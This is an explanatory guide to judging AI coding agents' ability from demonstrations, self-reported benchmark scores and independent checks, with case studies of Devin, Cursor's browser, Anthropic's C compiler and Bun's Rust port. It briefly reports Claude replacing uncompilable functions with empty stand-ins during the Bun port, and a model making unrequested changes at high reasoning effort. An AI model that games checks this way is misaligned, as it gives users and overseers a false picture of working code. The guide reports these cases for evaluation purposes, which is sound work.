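# How to evaluate the coding ability of AI systems from different kinds of evidence

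## What coding ability means and what counts as evidence of it

The coding ability of an AI system is how well it writes and changes software to meet someone's request. In early tests, a language model (a program that continues a text piece by piece) wrote a single function from a description, and a grader ran the result. Most current systems are coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and keep working on a programming task over many steps. People ask them to fix bugs in large existing programs, add features and sometimes build whole applications.

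Claims about coding ability rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. A company shows a program that its agent built, or publishes its model's score on a set of test problems. The agent ends each job with a message about what it did. Sometimes a person with no stake in the result checks the code. Methods for weighing these kinds of evidence are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

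### One bug, from instruction to merge

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from August 2026, asks a coding agent to fix a small command-line program that searches a set of records but crashes when the search term is empty. The request reads: "Empty searches crash. Make them print no results and return 0." (Returning 0 signals that the program finished without an error.) Ordinary searches must still work as before, and the agent must ask before it changes the way people call the program.

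A model only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It does these things through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits while it works on a task. As the software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the harness first sends the model a long set of standing instructions, which the user does not see, along with the available tools and the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a request, the harness extracts it, runs the tool and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole exchange each time. Many harnesses also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers.

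To fix the empty-search bug, the model might first request a text search for the code that handles empty queries and get back the matching lines from the harness. It then asks to run the tests for empty queries, and the output shows two failures. Next it writes an edit, perhaps three lines that return an empty list when the search term is empty, and the harness saves the edit to disk. The model then requests the tests again, a style checker, and finally the diff, which lists the lines that the edit removed and added. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting another tool. The set of changes to the existing code is called the patch, and the agent's own account of what it changed, ran and found is called its work report.

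The tests in that loop are short programs that each run a piece of the software and compare its output with the correct output. Together they make up the project's test suite. A careful programmer who fixed this bug would add a test that searches for an empty term and checks that the software returns no results and a 0. That test fails before the patch and passes after it. The older tests, for ordinary searches, should pass both before and after. They catch fixes that break something else.

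To get a patch into a shared project, its author opens a pull request, which submits the patch for review. According to *Pull requests*, part of the manual for the widely used code-hosting site GitHub, reviewers can see the description and discussion, the diff, and the results of automatic checks, among other things. Many of those checks come from continuous integration, a practice in which a server builds the software and runs the test suite whenever somebody adds a change to the shared code. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, a change that passes all of these tests is ready for a colleague to review or merge.

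Merging a patch means combining it with the project's main copy. A maintainer decides which patches to merge, and maintainers sometimes reject patches that pass every test, for instance because the fix is in the wrong place. Some projects enforce both testing and review through protected branches, which GitHub's glossary describes as versions of the code into which nobody can merge a change until the required checks pass and the required reviewers approve.

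### What a complete claim contains

Suppose a maintainer merges the empty-search patch and somebody announces that the agent "can fix bugs". That is true of this bug, but it gives readers almost no idea whether the agent can fix the next one. A complete claim includes the system and its harness, the kind of task, the limits on time and attempts, any human help, and the standard of success. Without these details, two people can agree that an agent fixes bugs and mean quite different things.

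People also use the word "agent" loosely. UT Austin distinguishes Claude Code, a harness, from Claude Fable 5, a model, but people often name only the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists other factors that affect a result: which of the project's files the harness retrieves, which tools it offers, how many retries it allows, and whether the agent can run tests. In a harness that cannot run tests, the model has no way to find out that its fix contains a typing error. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for each pair of harness and model, because a pass rate listed under the model's name alone mixes the effects of both. Results also depend on the versions used and the company that runs the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,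 a group of government bodies, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

An agent's success also depends on the kind of bug. The empty-search crash happens every time, in a small program, and the bug report includes the cause. A complaint that search "sometimes" misses a record is different if it concerns a private program of two million lines and nobody has been able to reproduce the fault. An agent could fix nearly every bug of the first kind and almost none of the second. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they begin, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. Results from tests that include only clearly described crashes in small programs don't show how well an agent fixes intermittent bugs in large ones.

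The budget changes the numbers more than newcomers expect. A model's output varies from run to run, so one attempt is one draw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains two measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

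pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%. Using pass@3 also assumes that somebody can pick out the working patch, which may be most of the job for a real user. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but Anthropic points out that several may fail together because the machine ran short of memory. Time, money and reasoning effort are also part of the budget, since more of each generally improves results.

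Write-ups can easily leave out human help, and without a record of it, nobody can separate the agent's share of a success from the human's. A person who tells the agent which file contains the bug has done part of the work, as has one who sees a bad first patch and types "try again, but leave ordinary searches alone". Other help has little to do with coding, such as logging in to a website that blocks automated visitors. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) would allow people to clear such obstacles if they record when, why and how they stepped in.

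The last consideration is the standard of success. The search program could count as fixed by at least four standards: the crash has stopped, the new test and all the old ones pass, a maintainer has merged the patch, or nobody has had to undo it six months later. Each is harder to meet than the one before, and people use the word "fixed" for all of them. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an evaluation overstates capability when it equates working software with good overall quality, because programmers also need code that is reliable and that others can maintain.

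With every part filled in, the same three words can stand for either of these invented claims:

- Model M in harness H stopped a crash in a small public program on the fourth attempt, after a person pointed it to the faulty file.
- Model M in harness H received 100 consecutive bug reports from private projects, with one attempt at each and no human help, and maintainers merged 60 of its patches.

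### How a grader can be wrong

Most published figures are based on whether code passes tests, because no one has time to read thousands of patches. The figures usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how builders can turn an old bug fix into such a task. For the search program, the builders would give the agent the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. They would withhold the reference patch, which is the human-written solution they used to build the task, and the held-out tests, which grade the agent's solution.

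A false acceptance occurs when a grader passes a patch that does not fulfill the request. For example, a patch might make the search program catch every error and print nothing. The empty search no longer crashes, so the new test passes. But a search that fails because the records are missing now looks like a search with no matches, and the grader will accept the patch unless a test covers that case.

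A false rejection is the opposite error, in which a grader fails a patch that does what the request asked. For example, "print no results" can mean printing nothing or printing the words "No results", and a test that accepts only one of these outputs fails a patch that produces the other. Anthropic describes the same fault in a task that asked for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests checked only one location.

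Contamination means a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data, so the model's score partly measures memory. If the search program is public and its maintainers fixed the crash in 2019, a model may have trained on the fix. Benchmark builders can lower the risk by keeping the questions or the answers private, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises.

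*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of capability: the benchmark matches the work in question, the solution does not come from earlier exposure to the answer, and the grader rejects incorrect code. A failure of any one condition undermines the score in a different way, and fixing one problem does not fix the others.

### The kinds of evidence

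A demonstration is a single piece of work chosen to illustrate what a system can do, such as a video of an agent repairing the search program in four minutes. It can establish that the agent is capable of the repair, but not how often it succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues note that one success under favorable conditions may reveal little about a typical attempt.

A self-reported result comes from the party whose system it describes. Typically, a developer runs its own model on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, a collection of bug fixes from public Python projects, and publishes the percentage of tasks solved. Because the benchmark covers many tasks, the result gives some indication of how often the system succeeds, unlike a demonstration of a single task. However, the developer still chooses the harness, the budget and which benchmarks to include in the announcement.

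Ordinary users see work reports more than other kinds of evidence, since every finished job produces one. Anthropic uses the example of a flight-booking agent to distinguish the transcript of a job from its outcome. The agent's closing message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the search program, the code is the equivalent of the database. UT Austin asks students what to inspect first when an agent says it has finished. The choices include the last sentence of the agent's message and the diff with its test output. The diff and test output are better to inspect first because a person can check them against the program.

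The remaining kind of evidence is code changes that have been independently verified, meaning checked by a party that neither wrote the code nor gains from its passing. A volunteer maintainer who reviews an agent's pull request usually qualifies, but a maintainer employed by the company that sells the agent does not, however careful the review.

The categories overlap. A company's showcase project is usually both a demonstration and a self-reported result. It becomes stronger evidence if the company releases the code and an outsider tests it.

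### Four questions to ask of any of them

The value of evidence about coding ability depends partly on who chose the tasks. If a company had its AI system try to fix twenty bugs and filmed only the attempt that went well, the film would be accurate but misleading. Using a sample chosen in advance, such as the next hundred bugs that users report, prevents this kind of selection. Benchmarks have a milder version of the problem because their builders favor tasks that a machine can grade.

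The strength of the evidence depends partly on who or what judged the result, which may be the agent, its developer, a test suite or a maintainer. It matters whether the judge has a stake in the result and whether it can detect errors. A test suite has no stake, but it checks only the behavior its tests exercise. A neutral reviewer who skims the diff may miss as much.

A pass rate depends on whether the evaluator counts blocked runs as failures. Suppose an agent receives ten bugs, fixes eight, and produces nothing for the other two because the model's provider blocked the requests. Its pass rate is 80% if the blocked runs count and 100% if the evaluator drops them. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science tasks, handles this openly. It lists each agent's harness, version, reasoning effort and output limit, states that every agent ran each task once, and counts as failures two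 runs that a provider refused. An evaluator interested only in programming skill could defend leaving refusals out, but readers still need to know the rule and how many runs it affected.

An outsider should be able to repeat the check. That is easier than repeating the whole run, which may cost thousands of dollars and will not produce the same patch twice. Kapoor and colleagues ask experimenters to publish their agents' logs so that others can verify the analysis even when they can't reproduce the run. For the empty-search bug, an outsider needs only the old code, the patch, and a minute to run the program with an empty search box.

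## Demonstrations and showcase projects

A genuine video of an agent fixing the empty-search crash proves that the agent fixed it at least once. It leaves out any failed attempts, the other tasks the company considered, and any help people gave before the recording began. A demonstration of a much larger project, such as a whole web browser, has the same gaps, though the project's size can distract viewers from them.

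### What one success proves

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time and its developer makes 20 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success (pass@20) is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Seven attempts are already enough to make a success more likely than not.

A viewer who sees only a film of a success can't easily tell whether the agent succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. If the developer made 20 hidden attempts, the better agent would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the worse one would do so 88% of the time. The film is therefore weak evidence for the better agent, which is only 1.14 times as likely to produce one. If the developer had announced a single attempt beforehand, a success would have been much stronger evidence, because the better agent is nine times as likely to succeed on one attempt.

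A demonstration is very useful for ruling out agents that can barely do the task. In 20 tries, an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has about a 0.2% chance of producing a success to film, while an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 88% chance, roughly 440 times higher.

Selection bias can arise without anyone hiding a failure. If 20 companies each try something ambitious once, and only the company that succeeds writes about it, the public sees what it would have seen if one company had tried 20 times and hidden its 19 failures.

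All of this arithmetic assumes that the agent did what the caption describes. In two well-known cases, outsiders checked and found that the agent had done less than the caption described.

### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the startup Cognition Labs introduced Devin, a coding agent it called "the first AI software engineer". The company said that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and had resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench without help, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. It published videos as evidence. Gergely pointed out at the time, in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, that the benchmark figure meant about one issue in seven, and that outsiders had little evidence besides the videos.

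One video showed Devin doing an Upwork job. A month later the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs examined the video in detail, and 80 Level summarized the findings of the channel and other critics in *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing image-recognition models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post, which left out the request for instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin found and fixed an error, but the error was in a file Devin had created. The words "road damage" in the search box suggested that someone had searched for a suitable job. Devin took many hours, while the host of Internet of Bugs answered the client's actual question in about 30 minutes.

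Picking a flattering example is ordinary marketing, as 80 Level concedes, but leaving out half of the request is more serious because the video then shows success at a different task from the one the client posted.

A team at the research company Answer.AI, including Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker, later used Devin for a month and recorded the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin failed at 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at three, and the other three were inconclusive. Two of the successes were the team's first experiments, in which Devin copied data from one web service to another and built a tracker for the positions of planets. A video of those two would have been impressive, but Devin succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks.

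The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would succeed at. In one failure, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support. In another, it produced a color theme for a website that looked right, but the colors came from the default theme and the new one had no effect.

Three successes in 20 tasks is 15%, close to Cognition's own benchmark figure. A system with that success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Twenty tasks from one team is a small sample, and Devin's results from that period don't show how well current agents perform. Still, the month of ordinary use gave buyers a rough idea of what would happen if they tried Devin themselves, which the video could not do.

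### Cursor's browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on building a web browser from scratch. The company said the agents wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files in close to a week, and it published the code along with a short screen recording.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made larger claims on X. In a passage quoted by nindalf, a Hacker News commenter, he put the total at more than three million lines. He called the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into an image, "from-scratch" and said it had its own system for running JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages. He added that the browser "kind of works". The announcement drew over six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

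*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) describes a programmer's attempt to build the browser two days after Cursor's post. The build stopped with 34 errors. The programmer then went back through about 100 commits (saved changes in the project's history) and found none that compiled cleanly. The project's automatic checks were also failing, and patches had been accepted anyway. Cursor's post never explicitly said that the browser worked, as embedding-shapes acknowledged, but it gave no build instructions and did not identify a version that would reproduce the screenshots. As a minimum standard, embedding-shapes proposed that an announced browser should compile and display a trivial page.

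Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, replied on Hacker News (as wilsonzlin) that the experimental harness sometimes left the code in an incomplete state but did converge, and that he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following the new instructions on his own computer and getting a working browser window. Google's home page rendered mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a misplaced quotation mark appeared several times.

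In Willison's (2026) interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin explained why so many versions failed to compile. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once and making, by Lin's estimate, thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have made the agents wait for one another, so Lin tolerated small errors that other agents fixed a few commits later. This is compatible with the outsider's finding, because if new errors arrive as fast as agents fix old ones, each error can be fixed quickly without any version ever compiling. At that rate, 100 commits might also cover only a few minutes of work. Still, readers in mid-January had no way to tell which version, if any, had produced the pictures, and labeling one working version would have prevented most of the argument.

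The dispute over "from scratch" was harder to resolve. nindalf listed code libraries that the browser used, including html5ever and cssparser, which people wrote for Servo, an existing browser project, and concluded that the agents had merely connected other people's work. Lin disagreed. He accepted that agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, but said they were developing the JavaScript system, most of the page layout, page painting and much else within the project. The developer of Taffy, another of the libraries, confirmed in nindalf's thread that the browser used his code for two modern layout methods, and said the older methods seemed to be custom code.

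Lin was largely right that the agents had written a great deal, but Truell's description was wrong in places. Truell had said HTML parsing was built from scratch, but the browser used Servo's parser for at least part of it. The JavaScript system had begun as a copy of Lin's personal JavaScript parser project, and it was not running because an agent had switched it off while others worked on it. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves, so they had picked almost all of the libraries on their own.

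Cursor's main claim was about autonomy. How much people contributed during the runs is fairly clear, since Lin said that nobody could steer the system once it had its instructions, only stop it. How much they contributed to the repair is less clear. A commenter asked Lin what he had done between the failed builds and the working snapshot. The answer matters because a browser that agents finished alone would support a different claim from one that a person had to repair.

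Later that month, embedding-shapes, one person directing a single agent, built a rival browser in three days. Like Cursor's browser, it was written in Rust. Its 20,000 lines of code used no outside Rust libraries but relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that when he opened his blog in it, everything was in the right place, except for one missing image. He put Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many.

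The rival project undermines the use of size as evidence of difficulty. It suggested that a basic page renderer needs far less than Cursor's million lines and hundreds of agents, and that much of the original's size reflected how Cursor had built it. Before January, a reader might have taken those figures as a sign of how hard the task was. The rival does not refute Cursor's claim about running agents without supervision, because a skilled programmer guided the rival project throughout.

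### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration with much fuller disclosure. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, had set 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run, and an error in one can break every program it compiles. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

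The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler depends only on Rust's standard library. The agents therefore couldn't have downloaded a solution, but they could have drawn on code the model remembered, since it had probably seen the source code of public C compilers in training.

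A simple harness ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a job by saving a text file with the job's name in a shared folder, so that two agents would not do the same job. No agent coordinated the others. Carlini gave some agents standing roles, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation, and the rest generally took the next obvious problem.

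Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs, watched for recurring mistakes and added tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, he set up continuous integration with stricter rules. The agents wrote the compiler without step-by-step direction, but someone who understood their weaknesses well built the tests and checks that caught their mistakes.

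The task suited that approach unusually well. People had already written large test suites for C compilers, and these suites divide the job into hundreds of smaller ones, each with a clear sign of success. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one.

Linux brought this arrangement to a halt, because compiling it is a single task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini got around this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference:

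1. The harness compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection of the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the selected files.
3. If it failed, the harness moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the source of the fault.

Different random selections let the agents look for different bugs at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those took a further search. Few programming jobs come with a finished program against which an agent can check each piece of its work. Someone who asks for a new booking system, for example, does not have one.

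Carlini describes several limitations of the compiler. When a PC starts Linux, the first stage runs in an old 16-bit mode with a strict size limit of 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of code for that stage, so it calls GCC instead. It doesn't need GCC for this on the other two processor families. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. The compiler can't compile some projects, and the programs it does compile run more slowly than GCC's output even with GCC's optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes often broke something else.

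The claim "AI wrote a C compiler that builds Linux" is therefore true, with a qualification for PCs that Carlini disclosed himself. He also published the code, so readers did not have to rely on his list of faults. Outsiders later tested the compiler with randomly generated programs, and the compiler engineer Chris Lattner read its source.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. Bun kept having bugs in which the program used memory it had already released, or never released it. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust.

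Sumner (2026) opens *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by disclosing that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The port took 11 days from start to merge, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. No one can check that estimate, though Sumner is well placed to make it.

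Sumner was heavily involved. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and turned the results into a written guide. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the changes and with instructions to find reasons they were wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. His post describes two problems. Two minutes into the full run, agents began disrupting each other's uncommitted work. Later, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins.

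As with the compiler, a way to judge the result already existed. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite contains 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms Bun supports. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating this: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

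People could check much of this, and some did. heise's *AI Porting*, a German news report from the week of the merge, mentioned complaints that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass them. If true, this would have undermined the main evidence. Sumner, posting as Jarred on Hacker News, replied that the merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that he had not deleted or skipped any existing test or removed any of its checks. The changes are public, so a skeptic can count them, but counting may not settle the matter. In a thread about xiphias2's complaint, a critic linked to a change that added a pause to a test, which removes no checks but can hide a fault that depends on timing. xiphias2 later objected, more practically, that Sumner should have put the test changes in a separate pull request, where reviewers could have examined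 them without a million other lines.

Outsiders could also check whether anybody was using the Rust version of Bun. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run on it since June. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program file on his own machine and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. The first stable release of Bun in Rust followed in August.

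Prisma, whose hosting service runs customers' programs on Bun, had been struggling with two faults in the Zig version. Prisma (2026) compared a test build with the stable release by repeatedly reading the same stored file. The stable release passed 900 mebibytes of memory at around the 96th reading, while the test build peaked at about 118 mebibytes over 4,096 readings. The test build also fixed the other fault, which left database connections stuck after a server had been asleep. Prisma depends on Bun and so has an interest in its success, but it would also have suffered from a bad choice, and it limited its conclusion to the conditions its own service needs.

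Rust's compiler enforces memory safety, but programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler cannot guarantee are safe. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks a week after the merge and included the search command so that anyone could repeat the count. Two-thirds of the blocks were due to performance, the translation from Zig, or calls to code in other languages. The audit judged that most of the blocks could be removed. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) also summarizes a bug report about a function that was not marked unsafe but could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer owned, a problem that the passing test suite had not revealed.

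The best argument against the port rests on that weakness. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many in the Zig code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but his question deserves an answer regardless. Part of the answer is that a port has an easier standard to meet than new software. It needs to behave as the old program did, and a test suite developed alongside the old program is a reasonable record of that behavior. Sumner also says he read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original.

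The rest of the answer supports Kelley. The port passed every test before Sumner merged it, but he lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in Zig and broke in Rust. One came from a check that Claude translated almost word for word. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of the program, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive. A feature for web developers needed that code, so it worked in testing builds and failed in some released ones. Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19 regressions.

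Smaller ports can also pass their tests and still contain defects. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examines, among other work, a research system that rewrote standard command-line tools with a language model and kept a rewrite only if the existing tests still passed. A comparison of four of the rewritten tools with the original C on 8,574 cases found nine defects in three of them, all from rewrites that the system had logged as passing. One tool lost 4,095 bytes of the same file that its test used, but the test did not detect the loss because it sent the output to a special file that stores nothing.

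### What makes a demonstration strong evidence

Releasing the source code adds more to a demonstration's value as evidence than any other step, even when the code embarrasses the people who published it. Outsiders could test whether Cursor's browser compiled only because Cursor had released the source. Critics showed that it did not, and a few days later Willison showed that it did. Devin's critics had to work from a video. The release should include build instructions and identify the exact version that produced the published result.

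A full history that distinguishes people's changes from agents' changes can also show who wrote which part of a program and whether it worked before a person stepped in. Readers can't tell either from the finished program. Such a history would have settled the question about Lin's repair, and in Bun's case it let critics find individual changes to the tests.

A disclosure of the help an agent received should include the work people did before it started. Carlini's test machinery and Sumner's translation guide were probably as important as anything either man typed during the runs, and a company that wants the same result needs to know that it must supply the equivalent. The disclosure should also cover borrowed parts, such as GCC's assembler or Servo's parser.

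Developers rarely say how many attempts failed, although this is the only one of these disclosures that addresses selection directly. Carlini comes closest, having given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. He reports that those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Sumner describes false starts within a single port. Neither account gives the number of comparable projects that people started with the same model and abandoned. A recorded success looks the same whether it came from a single announced attempt or was the only success in 20 attempts, but the second case suggests a success rate of about 5%.

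## How developers measure and publish their own models' scores

Benchmark scores include failures, which most demonstrations leave out. Most scores in launch announcements come from the model's own developer, who often measures them before anyone else can use the model. The scores depend on a shared grading procedure and on settings that each developer chooses.

### From a bug report to a percentage

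One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that a function called kernS crashed when given the expression (2x)/(x − 1). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a well-made task. The grading works as follows:

1. The benchmark's software restores SymPy's code as it stood before the project fixed the bug.
2. The agent receives that code and the text of the bug report, and edits the files to produce a patch.
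3. The grader runs the fail-to-pass tests, which are held-out tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. Here, the test gives kernS the expression from the report and checks the answer.
4. The grader also runs the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix.
5. The task counts as resolved if every test in both groups passes.

There is no partial credit, and nobody reads the patch or compares it with the reference patch. A score of 80% on 500 tasks means that 400 patches passed all their tests.

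The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, but many are vague or unfairly tested. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three people judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68% of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest. Brand and Denain report that about 90% of those 500 would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from the web framework Django.

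SWE-Bench Pro is a later and harder set. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, and JavaScript or TypeScript (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The reference patches often change several files. People also wrote a specification for each task for the benchmark, which lists the requirements and explains how other code will call any new functions. OpenAI audited both versions in 2026 and stopped recommending either, but many model releases still include Pro scores.

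### Settings that move a score

The choice of harness usually affects scores less for newer models than it did for older ones. In 2024, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one, according to OpenAI. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares developers' own harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were higher in the developer's harness by 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is loose because different parties ran the tests, but it seems plausible that stronger models depend less on the harness.

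Many such comparisons run each model only once in each harness, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest Verified tasks, changing the harness reversed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model reversed 26%. On a set of 447 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

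The exceptions were large. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Dan and colleagues also found that the effect varied by model on a revised set of Pro tasks, where the spread across three harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. So the best guess for a current model is that the harness has a small effect, but a reader can't tell in advance which pairings of model and harness will be exceptions.

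The harness matters more when a model can take in only a little text at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. One version of the harness, which shortened old tool results and responded when the model stalled or repeated itself, raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Many current models can take in far more text, so the result applies mainly to small models and very long jobs.

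Reasoning effort can change a score by ten points or more. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at maximum effort, according to LLM Reference's collection of published scores, *DeepSWE 1.1*. But on FrontierCode, a benchmark that also grades code quality, the model did best at medium effort, according to Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). At the highest settings, it tended to lose marks for making unrequested changes.

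Anthropic averages five attempts at each task for its standard scores, which reduces noise without inflating the result, as choosing the best attempt would. SWE-bench's open leaderboard accepts systems that make several attempts and choose among them, so their scores are not comparable with those of a system that gets one attempt. Trying two harnesses and publishing the higher score is a milder form of selection. Alibaba did this for Qwen3.8-Flash on DeepSWE and said so in a footnote. If the two harnesses are equally good and their results are independent and normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ, the higher result will exceed the true value by σ/√π on average, or about 1.1 points if σ is 2 points.

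Some developers leave out tasks that won't run on their machines. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 Verified tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organization Epoch AI's description of how it runs the benchmark. Counting the 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's run as failures would lower a score of 75% to 71.6%, but the real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, including 11 that models have solved elsewhere, and calculates that omitting all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points. The version of the benchmark affects scores far more. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on Pro in Anthropic's test and 99.4% when Dan and colleagues ran it on Pro V2, a version in which they had repaired or removed faulty tasks.

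Every evaluator also has to decide when to stop an agent. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, but its patches passed on 65 of them. Epoch AI limits tokens instead. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together, and the main models scored significantly higher when it retested them. Its earlier figures had therefore understated what those models could do.

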